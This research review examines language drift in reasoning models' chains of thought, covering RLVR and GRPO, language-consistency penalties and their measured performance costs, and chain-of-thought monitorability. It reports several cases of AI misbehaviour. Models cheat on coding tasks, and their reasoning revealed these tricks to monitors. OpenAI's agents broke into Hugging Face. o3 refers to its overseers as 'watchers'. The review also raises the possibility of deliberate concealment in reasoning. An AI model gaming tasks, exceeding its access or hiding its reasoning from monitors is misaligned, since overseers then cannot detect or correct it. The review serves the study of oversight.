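# Penalising non-human language in chain-of-thought: what it costs and what it can reveal

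## Why reasoning models drift from ordinary language, and what a language penalty is

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It runs one pass through its network for each token, and each pass can do only a limited amount of computation. A chain of thought is the text a model writes to itself before its final answer. It eases this limit because each intermediate result the model writes down becomes part of the input to every later pass. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* illustrates this with 8,734 × 6,892. Most people lose track of the partial products in their heads, but with a pencil they can write down 17,468 (8,734 × 2) and move on. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

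The main training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually pure case. The Chinese company trained a model called R1-Zero with no human-written reasoning to imitate, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, whatever that reasoning looked like.

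For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. The algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then scored each attempt against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $A_i$ is its "advantage". Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones. A stray Chinese word in a right attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

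GRPO does include a penalty for straying from a reference model, which should keep the wording close to where it started. But DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the reference drifted too. Human languages also drift, but speakers have to rephrase when nobody understands them, and *On Thinkish* points out that a chain of thought has no listener.

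Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the argument formally. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the chain of thought, $y$ for the answer and $\pi$ for the model's probabilities. Then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\pi(z\mid x)$$

and the expected reward depends only on the left-hand side. Probability can move from readable chains to unreadable ones at no cost, provided the right answer follows just as often. Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR therefore sets no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce given texts) does set one.

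RLVR permits drift but doesn't necessarily cause it. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that drift comes with novel tasks, where the model has to discover new behaviour instead of using abilities it already has. They trained three small base models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on school maths problems, both by RLVR and by supervised fine-tuning. Three other small models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning. For Qwen, which could already solve roughly 60% of the problems before training, there was almost no difference. This fits the hypothesis, but the study used only one dataset, and Qwen was the only model for which the task was familiar, so something else peculiar to Qwen could explain the result equally well.

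### Four ways of leaving ordinary language

Language mixing is switching between human languages within one chain of thought. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and the essay *the unintelligibility is ours* found 至少 ("at least") in the English reasoning of a later model, DeepSeek V3.2. Someone who reads both languages can follow this easily. Bilingual people also mix languages in conversation, so Sullivan and Koller leave open how far mixing counts as drift.

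A model may also use familiar words in odd senses. For example, OpenAI's o3 writes "watchers" for the humans who might be checking on it. The sentences are still grammatical, but readers need to learn the model's meanings to understand them.

Compressed shorthand drops verbs, articles and sometimes spaces, as in hurried notes. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) gives the example "But tests only call verify and assert ok", followed later by "Many details. Hard." A programmer could probably follow this, at least for a while.

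Some chains of thought also contain apparent gibberish, such as o3's "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Jose discusses another o3 passage, which contains the line "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers". This looks like noise, but a reader who has seen "watchers" in other transcripts would know to flag it for a closer look. Whether reasoning is illegible, meaning that a competent reader cannot follow it, therefore depends partly on what that reader has seen before.

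Some research models reason in continuous vectors, passing long lists of numbers instead of text from one step to the next, so a language penalty has no words to score there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such models limit what an observer can see even without any training pressure to hide it. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, nobody has confirmed that any frontier model works this way. Press reports claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design, which keeps the written chain of thought but does more of the reasoning outside it. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A language penalty could keep such a model's text readable but would not apply to its unwritten reasoning.

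### What the strange text might be

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of the strange text and sorts them by whether the text is useful to the model and whether it amounts to thought. Most earlier speculation had focused on explanations in which it is both. Four explanations matter most for a language penalty.

The strange text may be a more efficient code that training favours because it carries meaning more compactly or precisely than English does. It would then be a private language that the model can use but a human reader can't understand.

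Alternatively, the extra tokens may only give the model more computation. Each one triggers another pass through the network, which can do useful work whatever the token is. 1a3orn describes a related idea, "context refresh", in which filler moves a stale line of reasoning further back in the context so that the model can make a fresh attempt.

The text may be vestigial: training reinforced it because it accompanied correct answers, although its content does no work. Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, gave the idea its name and its mechanism, which is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever correlated with reward, whether or not it caused the reward. 1a3orn compares an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game. (Jose stretches "vestigial" to cover tokens that trigger useful passes, and Biddulph objected that vestigial things are useless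 by definition. Here those tokens belong with the ones that buy computation.)

Finally, the gibberish may serve no purpose and be only a by-product of unstable training or of an error in the set-up that runs the finished model.

There is some evidence on each explanation, but its quality is uneven. The efficient-code account does not explain DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand well. DeepSeek penalised long reasoning when training that model, so its abbreviations should save tokens, but often they don't. "Dog" takes one token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" takes two. In a passage that *the unintelligibility is ours* examined, the shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were spelled out. Some of the Chinese insertions contain typing errors in which one character replaces another that sounds the same, as happens when people type Chinese phonetically. The model seems to be imitating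 people's hasty notes. That tells us little about o3, because its repeated "disclaim" doesn't resemble notes a person would write.

On vestigial text, a comment under 1a3orn's typology quotes Meta's report on its code model CWM. According to the report, gibberish usually earns less reward and fades early in reinforcement learning, but it can grow later if training has reinforced some gibberish attempts that succeeded. Biddulph describes the same mechanism, though the quoted passage doesn't establish that the gibberish played no part in those successes.

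Faulty serving has already misled one investigation. Jose had graded the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 (the successor to R1-Zero) at an average illegibility of 4.3, where higher is worse, with stretches of complete nonsense. The blogger nostalgebraist reran the same code with a different hosting company in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* and got an average of about 2.3, with no nonsense and more correct answers (40.5% against 36.6%). Jose found this "pretty convincing" and conceded that bad serving had contaminated the R1 results. Anyone claiming that a model has a private language should probably first check whether its reasoning is still illegible with a different host.

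1a3orn also considers a random walk, in which the language changes without becoming any better than English, and a conflict between learned habits that produces incoherence on unusual questions. Deliberate concealment is another possible cause, but 1a3orn doubts it as long as developers don't train on the content of the reasoning. The causes can also combine. For example, a verbal tic could start out vestigial, then help by clearing the context, and eventually become part of a working vocabulary.

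### The penalty and its price

A language penalty is any training signal that gives reasoning a lower score for leaving natural language. Rewarding reasoning for staying in natural language also counts, and under GRPO the two are exactly equivalent. If $c_i$ is the share of attempt $i$ written in natural language, adding a bonus $\lambda c_i$ to the reward and subtracting a penalty $\lambda(1-c_i)$ differ only by the constant $\lambda$, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

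The most common language penalty is a language-consistency reward, which rises with the share of the reasoning written in a target language. DeepSeek added one when it trained R1. This reward mainly catches language mixing. It misses "watchers" used in an odd sense and gibberish such as "disclaim disclaim vantage", because the words are all English. To penalise odd senses, shorthand or English-looking gibberish, a developer needs something like a legibility grader, a language model prompted to score how readable a chain of thought is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates legibility, whether a human can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same output. A language penalty aims at legibility, so even a perfect grader would not guarantee coverage.

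Developers want that legibility because people and automated monitors read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *On Thinkish* recounts an experiment in which Baker and colleagues caught about 60% of a model's most common cheating tricks on coding tasks from the code alone, and 95% when they also read the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them had it been running. In another incident report, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

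The performance tax is the task performance that a model loses when trained under a language penalty, compared with an otherwise identical model trained without it. Both should have the same starting model, data and amount of training, but few comparisons fully meet that standard. The size of the tax matters because developers compete. Davies and Bearman observe that most developers appear to value readable reasoning, yet each may hesitate to accept the tax without assurance that its rivals will too. A tax of a fraction of a point might go unnoticed, but a large one would give an advantage to any company that didn't use the penalty.

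Expectations about the size of the cost differ. In 2025, 1a3orn believed that there is some cost, and took this as a sign that random drift can't be the full explanation. Jose expected that the cost "wouldn't need to be very high". Sullivan and Koller claim to prove that limiting drift necessarily limits reward. Their theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because its measure of drift compares the model with human writing on the reasoning and the answer together, and human answers include mistakes. By this measure, a model's drift would grow without limit as it became certain of the right answers, even if it reasoned in faultless English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers, but argue that if a model gave human-like reasoning and then a correct answer to a problem people cannot solve, its words would have changed their meaning. But the model could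 also have written a new and correct argument in plain English, as mathematicians do. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem by experiment, and it does not estimate how much limiting drift would reduce reward.

### Used or needed

Much of the disagreement about strange text comes from confusing whether a model uses the text with whether it needs the strange language. To test use, we can remove the text and see if the finished model's answers get worse. Text is load-bearing if the finished model cannot reach its answer without the content. Need depends on whether the same model, trained to write plainly, could have done as well, and the performance tax bears on this question. Someone who takes notes in a personal shorthand will be lost without the notebook, but would have managed well in longhand.

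It is hard to tell whether a model relies on its reasoning, because removing the reasoning can hurt performance even if the model wasn't using it. Biddulph reports a test on a model trained to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule. With its reasoning, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When forced to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% if the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph interprets this to mean that the model had mostly stopped relying on its reasoning and did worse because the situation was unfamiliar.

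This distinction came up in the exchange over R1, after nostalgebraist concluded from the rerun that the gibberish was not helping the model reach the right answer. Jose replied that illegible reasoning might help a model but be worse than legible reasoning it could have used instead, and that this would still be a concern if the model could make better use of the text than monitors can. In response, nostalgebraist agreed and explained that "not helping" meant not helping compared with what the model could achieve if held to legible reasoning. The rerun had not tested whether the gibberish helped compared with stopping early.

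## Training runs that reward or require one language

The most direct evidence on how a language penalty affects performance comes from comparing training runs with and without one. Unlike a restriction imposed on a finished model, a penalty during training gives the model a chance to adapt. DeepSeek made this comparison on a small model in 2025, and several other groups have since run similar ones. Their results range from no measurable loss to a drop of 18 percentage points, and much of the difference seems to depend on which language the model has to use.

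### DeepSeek's reward and its ablation

*DeepSeek-R1* suggests a simple cause for R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese: the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. For R1's language-consistency reward, DeepSeek counted words:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{target-language words in the chain of thought}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek rewarded the model according to the proportion of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target was English, a chain of thought with 700 English words and 300 Chinese ones scored 0.7. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward, on both reasoning problems and general tasks such as writing. It reported "a slight degradation in the model's performance" and accepted the loss because people find the resulting text easier to read.

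The evidence for that remark is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. The supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes it in a paragraph. DeepSeek used a 7-billion-parameter model rather than the full R1. The model had already learned to reason by distillation (imitating reasoning written by another model), and DeepSeek trained it further with reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, with and without the language reward. Language consistency slowly got worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. The two runs performed comparably on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, but the run with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

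The "slight degradation" was found on code, in a model about a hundredth the size of R1. DeepSeek published the results as curves without final scores, so it is hard to say how slight the loss was or whether it would have disappeared in a repeat of the same run. The penalty also had little mixing to suppress. The model apparently kept most of its words in the target language even without the reward, since the scale on the consistency chart runs only from 0.86 to 1.00. It had also learned readable reasoning by imitation before the run, whereas R1-Zero developed its mixing while learning to reason, so the ablation doesn't show what R1-Zero would have lost if DeepSeek had penalised its mixing from the beginning.

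DeepSeek's scores at each stage of training don't isolate the language reward's effect on accuracy, because the checkpoints differ in too many other ways. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, and the R1 checkpoint that followed the first round of training with the language reward solved 74.0%. But R1 had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on a small set of readable examples, and its score just after that was 59.0%. The drop therefore came before the language reward, and the training that included the reward recovered most of it. The finished R1 reached 79.8% after more data and training.

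### How the scoring weighs language against correctness

The formula for the reward already says something about where a tax could come from. Let $a_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $c_i$ be the share of its reasoning in the target language, and let $w$ be the weight on language:

$$r_i = a_i + w\,c_i$$

If a right answer earns 1, DeepSeek's direct addition of the language reward gives that reward a weight of $w=1$. For any weight $w$, a wrong attempt written wholly in the target language earns $w$, and a right attempt that is 70% in the target language earns $1+0.7w$. The wrong attempt scores higher only if $0.3w>1$, which requires a weight above about 3.3. More generally, the weight has to exceed $1/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the share of the right attempt written in the target language. At DeepSeek's weight, a right answer with some foreign words still beats any wrong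 one, but a right answer reasoned entirely in another language ($c=0$) only ties with a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language.

Other additive rewards have used lower weights. For example, *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a medical reasoning method, CURE-Med, that gives correctness a weight of 0.65 and language consistency 0.30. (It enforces the language only on the final answer, so it doesn't constrain the reasoning.)

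GRPO, however, converts these rewards into advantages by comparing the attempts at each question. Here are four attempts at one question, with $w=1$:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100% target language | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1.00 |
| Right, 70% target language | 1.7 | +0.67 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, 100% target language | 1.0 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, 70% target language | 0.7 | −1.25 | −1.00 |

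Training still makes the correct but mixed-language attempt more likely, though by less than it would without the language reward. With $w=0.1$, the attempt's advantage would be +0.97, and the language reward would have little effect.

When all the attempts are right, however, correctness adds the same amount to every reward and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Suppose 15 of the 16 correct attempts are entirely in the target language and one contains 10% foreign words. The mixed one gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer among 15 right ones. Lowering the weight $w$, even to 0.01, doesn't change this, because $w$ multiplies both the differences between the rewards and the standard deviation, so it cancels. The same thing happens when all the attempts are wrong.

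A language reward with a modest weight is therefore unlikely to do harm by making wrong answers score higher than right ones. Harm would more plausibly come from questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, where language alone decides what training reinforces. On very easy questions, the model learns to drop foreign words from reasoning that works. Its accuracy there doesn't suffer, since it can evidently solve those questions without mixing languages, but the habit may carry over to harder questions where mixing would have helped. On the hardest questions, the model learns to avoid mixing even though its answers are still wrong. If mixing occasionally led to a solution there, the penalty might make it rare before training had a success to reward. This is a deduction from the formula, and DeepSeek did not report results by difficulty, but it is a reason to check for lower accuracy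 on hard problems first.

The effect also depends on how the algorithm normalises rewards. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, which modified GRPO so that the weight on the language reward no longer cancels. Mistral subtracted the mean reward for each question, then divided by the spread across a whole minibatch, which contains attempts at many questions. A correct answer earned 0.9 and consistent language 0.1, so even when every attempt at a question was right, the push towards one language was still about a ninth as strong as the push towards correct answers on other questions.

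Without a language constraint, Mistral's early runs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. To prevent this, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and gave the 0.1 bonus when an automatic classifier assigned the problem, the reasoning and the answer to the same language. *Magistral* reports that the model then followed the user's language with minimal switching "while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks", but gives no scores with that claim. It would not be surprising if any loss in performance were small, because the bonus was small and a classifier that picks one language for a whole text will probably overlook a stray word.

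### Drifting into English

DeepSeek's model had to stay in a language it knew well, while *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) looks at models that have to reason in languages they know less well. It reports training three small models with GRPO on school maths problems from GSM8K, translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. The reward depended only on the answer, and the study tracked how much of the reasoning stayed in the question's language.

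The clearest case was Llama-3.2-3B on the Ukrainian problems. Its accuracy rose by 17 points, to 70.9%, while the Ukrainian share of its words fell from about 83% to 0.3%, with nearly all the rest in English. Both changes happened between steps 100 and 250 of training. The study calls this "cross-lingual collapse" and explains it as we would expect from GRPO. The model occasionally uses English, English succeeds more often, and each success makes the model more likely to use it again.

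The same model hardly drifted in Chinese or Japanese. A language's presence in the training data only partly explains this, since Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept to Ukrainian and collapsed in Thai, while Llama did the opposite. Harder training problems also increased drift. After 2,000 steps of training on Korean school problems, Qwen still wrote 94% of its words on the school-level test in Korean. This fell to 14.5% when the training included harder problems as well.

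The study then repeated the Ukrainian run with a language-consistency reward modelled on DeepSeek's. The reasoning stayed in Ukrainian, but accuracy rose noticeably less than without the reward. The study shows this result only as a curve and calls the loss "modest". In Korean, Qwen scored 31.5% on a general-knowledge test without the reward and 31.0% with it. That half-point difference could easily be chance, and the model trained without the reward had stayed mostly in Korean anyway, so there was little to correct.

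Two other ways of keeping Llama in Ukrainian give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost. Sampling less randomly during training, which makes the model less likely to produce English, left about 81% of the words in Ukrainian and lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 65.6%. Training on four languages at once kept a similar share of words in Ukrainian and lowered accuracy to 63.5%. On MATH500, a harder test, accuracy fell by 10 and 14 points, respectively. Some of this loss is probably unrelated to language, since less random sampling also reduces exploration of new solutions.

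The model that drifted was writing in English, which far more developers can read than Ukrainian. The reward made its reasoning more useful to a Ukrainian-speaking user but less useful to an English-speaking overseer.

### A strict reward, and help from English

The most encouraging claim comes from Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Natively*, who report nearly 100% language consistency together with better performance. They trained their M-Thinker models on maths problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Instead of adding a bonus, they made the language a condition:

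$$
R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is wrong or any other language appears}\\ a\,(1+m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

As before, $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term $m$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the intermediate results match those in the model's own correct English solution to the same problem. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges the match. This is meant to use the model's stronger English reasoning to guide its reasoning in other languages.

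Under this rule, a wrong answer in Thai (0) scores higher than a right answer reasoned in English (−1). *R3S* (2026) uses a milder reward with the same order: 1 for a right answer in the right language, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right language, and 0 for any answer in the wrong language. An additive reward would need a language weight above 1 to produce this order.

Zhang and colleagues compared M-Thinker with versions of the same starting models that they trained on the same problems but with different rewards. One version received a reward for accuracy alone, and another received the Magistral-style mixture of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for language. The table gives averages over the five training languages on MMATH, a multilingual set of 374 maths problems. "Consistency" is the percentage of responses written entirely in the language of the question.

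| Training | Accuracy (7B) | Consistency (7B) | Accuracy (1.5B) | Consistency (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after fine-tuning | 54.9 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Accuracy reward only | 65.9 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy plus small language bonus | 56.6 | 76.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 |
| Strict language rule, no English matching | – | – | 31.7 | 99.2 |
| M-Thinker, one round | 57.2 | 99.2 | 35.6 | 99.2 |
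| M-Thinker, two rounds | 63.7 | 98.3 | 42.7 | 99.5 |

The "better performance" refers to a combined measure that counts an answer only if it is both correct and in the right language. The accuracy-only models score 0 on this measure in all five languages, but they still lead on accuracy alone. After one round of training on the same problems, the larger M-Thinker is 8.7 points behind in accuracy and the smaller one is 14.4 points behind. A second round closes most of the gap for the larger model, but the accuracy-only model didn't get a second round, so we don't know how much further it would have improved.

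The cleanest estimate of how much the language rule lowers scores comes from the small model trained under the strict rule without the English-matching reward. This run differs from the accuracy-only run only in the language rule, and it scores 18 points lower. Adding the English-matching reward recovers about 4 of those points. The same reward added only 0.2 points for a model that was free to reason in English, which fits the idea that it transfers a skill the model already has in English.

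In a single training run with the small language bonus, the larger model complied in some languages but not in others. In Korean it never complied, and it solved 66.9% of the problems, slightly more than the 65.2% it managed with the accuracy reward alone. In Japanese it complied 91% of the time and solved 47.0% instead of 66.1%. Accuracy fell by 16 points in Thai, 8 in French and 5 in Portuguese. These differences make more sense if the model reasons better in Portuguese than in Japanese. If it needed a private code to reason well, its accuracy would presumably have fallen about equally in every language.

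The same language detector enforces the rule and measures compliance, which weakens the claim of near-perfect consistency. People who checked a sample of responses from the two-round models also found words from another language in 29% of the small model's responses and 7% of the larger one's. The English-matching reward relies on a judge, and a model might learn to raise the judge's score instead of reasoning well. *Show Your Work in Swahili* avoids judged rewards for this reason.

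### A run with almost no tax

A comparison from September 2026 gives a very different result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, started from Qwen3-4B and first fine-tuned it on about 43,000 worked solutions in six languages. They then applied reinforcement learning (PPO, an older relative of GRPO that doesn't compare attempts within a group) with different rewards. A control run received a reward for correctness alone. The other run began with an additive reward and later switched to a gated one:

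$$R_{\text{add}}=0.7\,a+0.3\,c \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gate}}=a\,(0.7+0.3\,c)$$

The additive version gives a wrong answer up to 0.3 for being in the right language, while the gated version gives the language bonus only when the answer is correct.

Across five languages other than English, the control run ended with 60.5% of its answers correct and 8.7% of its responses in the language of the question. The run with the language term ended with 60.1% correct and 99.8% in the right language. The 0.4-point gap in accuracy on 70 competition problems is too small to interpret, so the language term appears not to have reduced accuracy.

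The reward was not the only difference between the two runs, though. The run with the language term trained for longer, with larger batches later on, which could have made up for a loss in accuracy. It also had a tighter limit on response length in its later phase, which may have held it back. More importantly, neither run improved on the 61.4% that the fine-tuned model had already scored. In the other studies, favouring one language mainly reduced the gain from reinforcement learning, and here there was no gain to reduce.

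The control run may have gone back to English, even though English didn't make it more accurate, because English reasoning was more likely to finish. After fine-tuning, 21% of the responses in other languages got stuck in loops or ran out of space, compared with 3% in English, and the training penalised overlong responses. If so, the model switched from its users' languages to English for a reason that had little to do with the quality of its reasoning. We should therefore be careful about assuming that a model drifts towards the language it reasons best in.

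Prior practice in the target language may explain why accuracy fell so much less for Li and colleagues' model than for M-Thinker. Their model already reasoned in the right language 99.4% of the time before reinforcement learning began, compared with 14% for the 7B model that became M-Thinker. A model with plenty of practice in the target language has less to gain from switching. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also cites a small-model experiment in which a language term restored consistency without reducing accuracy, but this second-hand report carries less weight.

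Fine-tuning can itself lower a model's accuracy, so comparing scores before and after it can overstate the effect of changing the reasoning language. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got 76.2% of the non-English problems right, mostly by reasoning in English. Afterwards it reasoned in the right language and got 61.4%. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy on English solutions only, and its accuracy in English fell from 86.2% to 74.5%, almost the same as the multilingual model's 74.1%. The most likely cause of the drop in English is the additional fine-tuning, which seems to have overwritten some of the released model's careful earlier training.

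### How a constraint can help

A constraint such as a language rule can never raise the best attainable score. The models that reason only in Thai, for example, are a subset of all possible models, and the best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set. Taken at face value, "better performance" under a language rule seems to contradict this.

But no training run finds the best attainable model. Let $J^*$ be the best accuracy that any version of the model could reach and $J^*_L$ the best that a version keeping to language $L$ could reach. Let $s$ and $s_L$ be the amounts by which the free run and the constrained run fall short of their respective bests. The measured tax is then

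$$(J^*-s)-(J^*_L-s_L)=(J^*-J^*_L)-(s-s_L)$$

The first bracket can't be negative, but the second can have either sign. If the free run wastes much of its training on unstable or repetitive text, a language constraint might reduce that waste and bring the constrained run closer to its own, lower ceiling. If that effect is large enough, the constrained model performs better. The language reward also gives GRPO a training signal on questions where every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, which may help or may just be a distraction.

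A measured tax of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The model may have had no use for the language it gave up, or the language may have been useful and the constraint made training enough more efficient to roughly offset its loss. Repeating both runs with more training would help distinguish these cases, because $s$ and $s_L$ should shrink as training goes on while the difference between the ceilings stays. None of these studies trained long enough, or at enough different lengths, to do this.

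### Mixed languages in the training data

The experiments described so far treat language mixing as a fault to remove. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught it to models in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*. They asked a larger model to solve Korean questions in three ways: reasoning in English, in Korean, or mostly in English with names, quotations and key terms left in Korean. Of the mixed solutions, they kept only those in which 5% to 20% of the characters were Korean. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on each kind of reasoning, without reinforcement learning.

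On translated competition maths, models trained to reason only in Korean did far worse than those trained to reason only in English. Gemma-3-4B scored 25.6% with Korean and 48.1% with English, while Kanana-1.5-8B scored 31.8% and 60.5%. With mixed-language reasoning, Gemma scored 55.8%, above its English result, and Kanana scored 57.4%, below its English result. Mixed reasoning beat English in all four remaining comparisons, which covered Korean language and culture and a broad range of exam subjects. The largest of these gains was Kanana's on the culture test, where it scored 74.6% with mixed reasoning, 66.2% with English and 67.2% with Korean.

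Son and colleagues give the plausible reason that a model reasoning in English about a Korean question has to translate it first, and may mistranslate a term and then lose track of the original wording. Keeping the Korean term avoids this. If so, mixing languages can work better than using either one alone, and a strict penalty on mixing would remove that benefit.

The size of that loss in performance is uncertain. Each score in this comparison comes from a single evaluation, so the smaller gaps, such as 64.4% against 64.0%, mean little. The larger losses with Korean-only reasoning may partly be due to worse training examples, if the teacher model reasons less well in Korean. The researchers also designed this mixture themselves, whereas R1-Zero's mixing came out of reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that it served the same purpose.

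### The language the model gives up

Most of these studies measure how much performance a model loses when it has to leave its strongest language. Without a penalty, the models went back to English, which people can read. Performance fell when they were made to reason in Ukrainian, Japanese or Thai, and it fell most where the model was weakest. Keeping an English-speaking model in plain English is different, because the model would keep the human language it knows best and give up only its private language, if it has one.

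The 18-point loss for the small M-Thinker model is therefore very weak evidence of how much performance o3 would lose if it were stopped from writing "disclaim disclaim illusions". DeepSeek's ablation is a closer comparison, because its model had to stop mixing languages and presumably return to one of its strong ones, and its performance fell only slightly. But that model hadn't mixed languages much, and the words it mixed were ordinary human ones.

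An older experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of legibility itself on performance. In 2024, before long chains of thought became standard, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a smaller model could check, a method they called a prover-verifier game. People also found these solutions easier to check, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. This loss became known as the "legibility tax". Both models wrote their solutions in English for someone else to read, so the loss came from explaining more clearly rather than from changing language.

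## Holding a trained model to one language when it answers

Another way to test whether a model benefits from mixing languages is to stop a trained model from mixing them. This needs no new training run, so university groups can try it on fairly large models. Three studies from 2025 did this, and a fourth compared mixed and unmixed answers without intervening. Their results seem to conflict. Keeping a model to one language lowered its score by several points in one study and more than doubled its accuracy in part of another. Much of the difference comes from which language each study pushed the model towards.

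### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Constrained decoding sets the probability of the unwanted tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

$$p'(t)=\begin{cases}p(t)/m & \text{if token } t \text{ is allowed}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose a model writing in Chinese gives the English word "undefined" a probability of 60% and two Chinese equivalents 30% and 10%. A Chinese-only mask removes the English word and raises the other two to 75% and 25%, without changing the model itself.

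The mask acts only on the next token, so it can lead the model into text it would rarely write. Suppose the model starts half its solutions with method A and half with method B. Without the mask, it then uses an English term in 98% of the A solutions and 2% of the B solutions. If we let it write freely and kept only the all-Chinese solutions, 98% of them would use method B. Under the mask, half of the solutions use method A, and each continues in Chinese, which the model would normally do after A only 2% of the time.

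A mask also needs a list of tokens to block. Chinese characters are easy to list, but no list can block "watchers" in o3's odd sense while allowing the ordinary one. These experiments therefore test only mixing between human languages, not the stranger kinds of text.

### Keeping a bilingual model in Chinese

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, first asked which stage of training leads models to mix English and Chinese. They gave MATH500 problems in both languages to successive models from the same families. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the base model switched languages at least once on 15% of the Chinese problems. The rate was 9% for the version fine-tuned on human-written answers and human preferences, and 77% for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model trained by RLVR. QwQ-32B-Preview switched on only 0.6% of the English problems.

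This points to RLVR, but the DeepSeek models fit that explanation less well. R1-Zero, which had no language reward, mixed languages on 11% of the Chinese problems, while R1, which had one, did so on 27%. Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method, which always picks the most probable token, may have hidden R1-Zero's mixing. The models also differ in more than RLVR, and Li and colleagues call their claim about the training stage preliminary.

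Over 1,800 steps of GRPO training, the share of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100%. Up to step 800, the mixed responses earned more reward on average than the unmixed ones (0.68 against 0.44 at that step), so GRPO would have reinforced them. At step 1,200, the unmixed responses earned more (0.61 against 0.56). The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests there may have been only 64 responses per checkpoint, and about nine unmixed ones at step 1,200. The 25% starting rate is odd because the problems were in English, and two larger models distilled from R1 never mixed languages on English problems in the main comparison.

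The main experiment then barred English words from QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to the Chinese problems but allowed formulas. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to 85.0%, a net loss of about 28 problems out of 500. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

Some of the switches look useful. In one solution the model switches to English to say that a division is "undefined". The English word is more precise than a common Chinese equivalent, which can also mean "meaningless", and it takes one token instead of two. The model also uses English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". Other switches, such as ending a Chinese solution with "Final Answer" in English, probably don't help with the mathematics. Sometimes the model changes language altogether when it gets stuck, but it often fails anyway.

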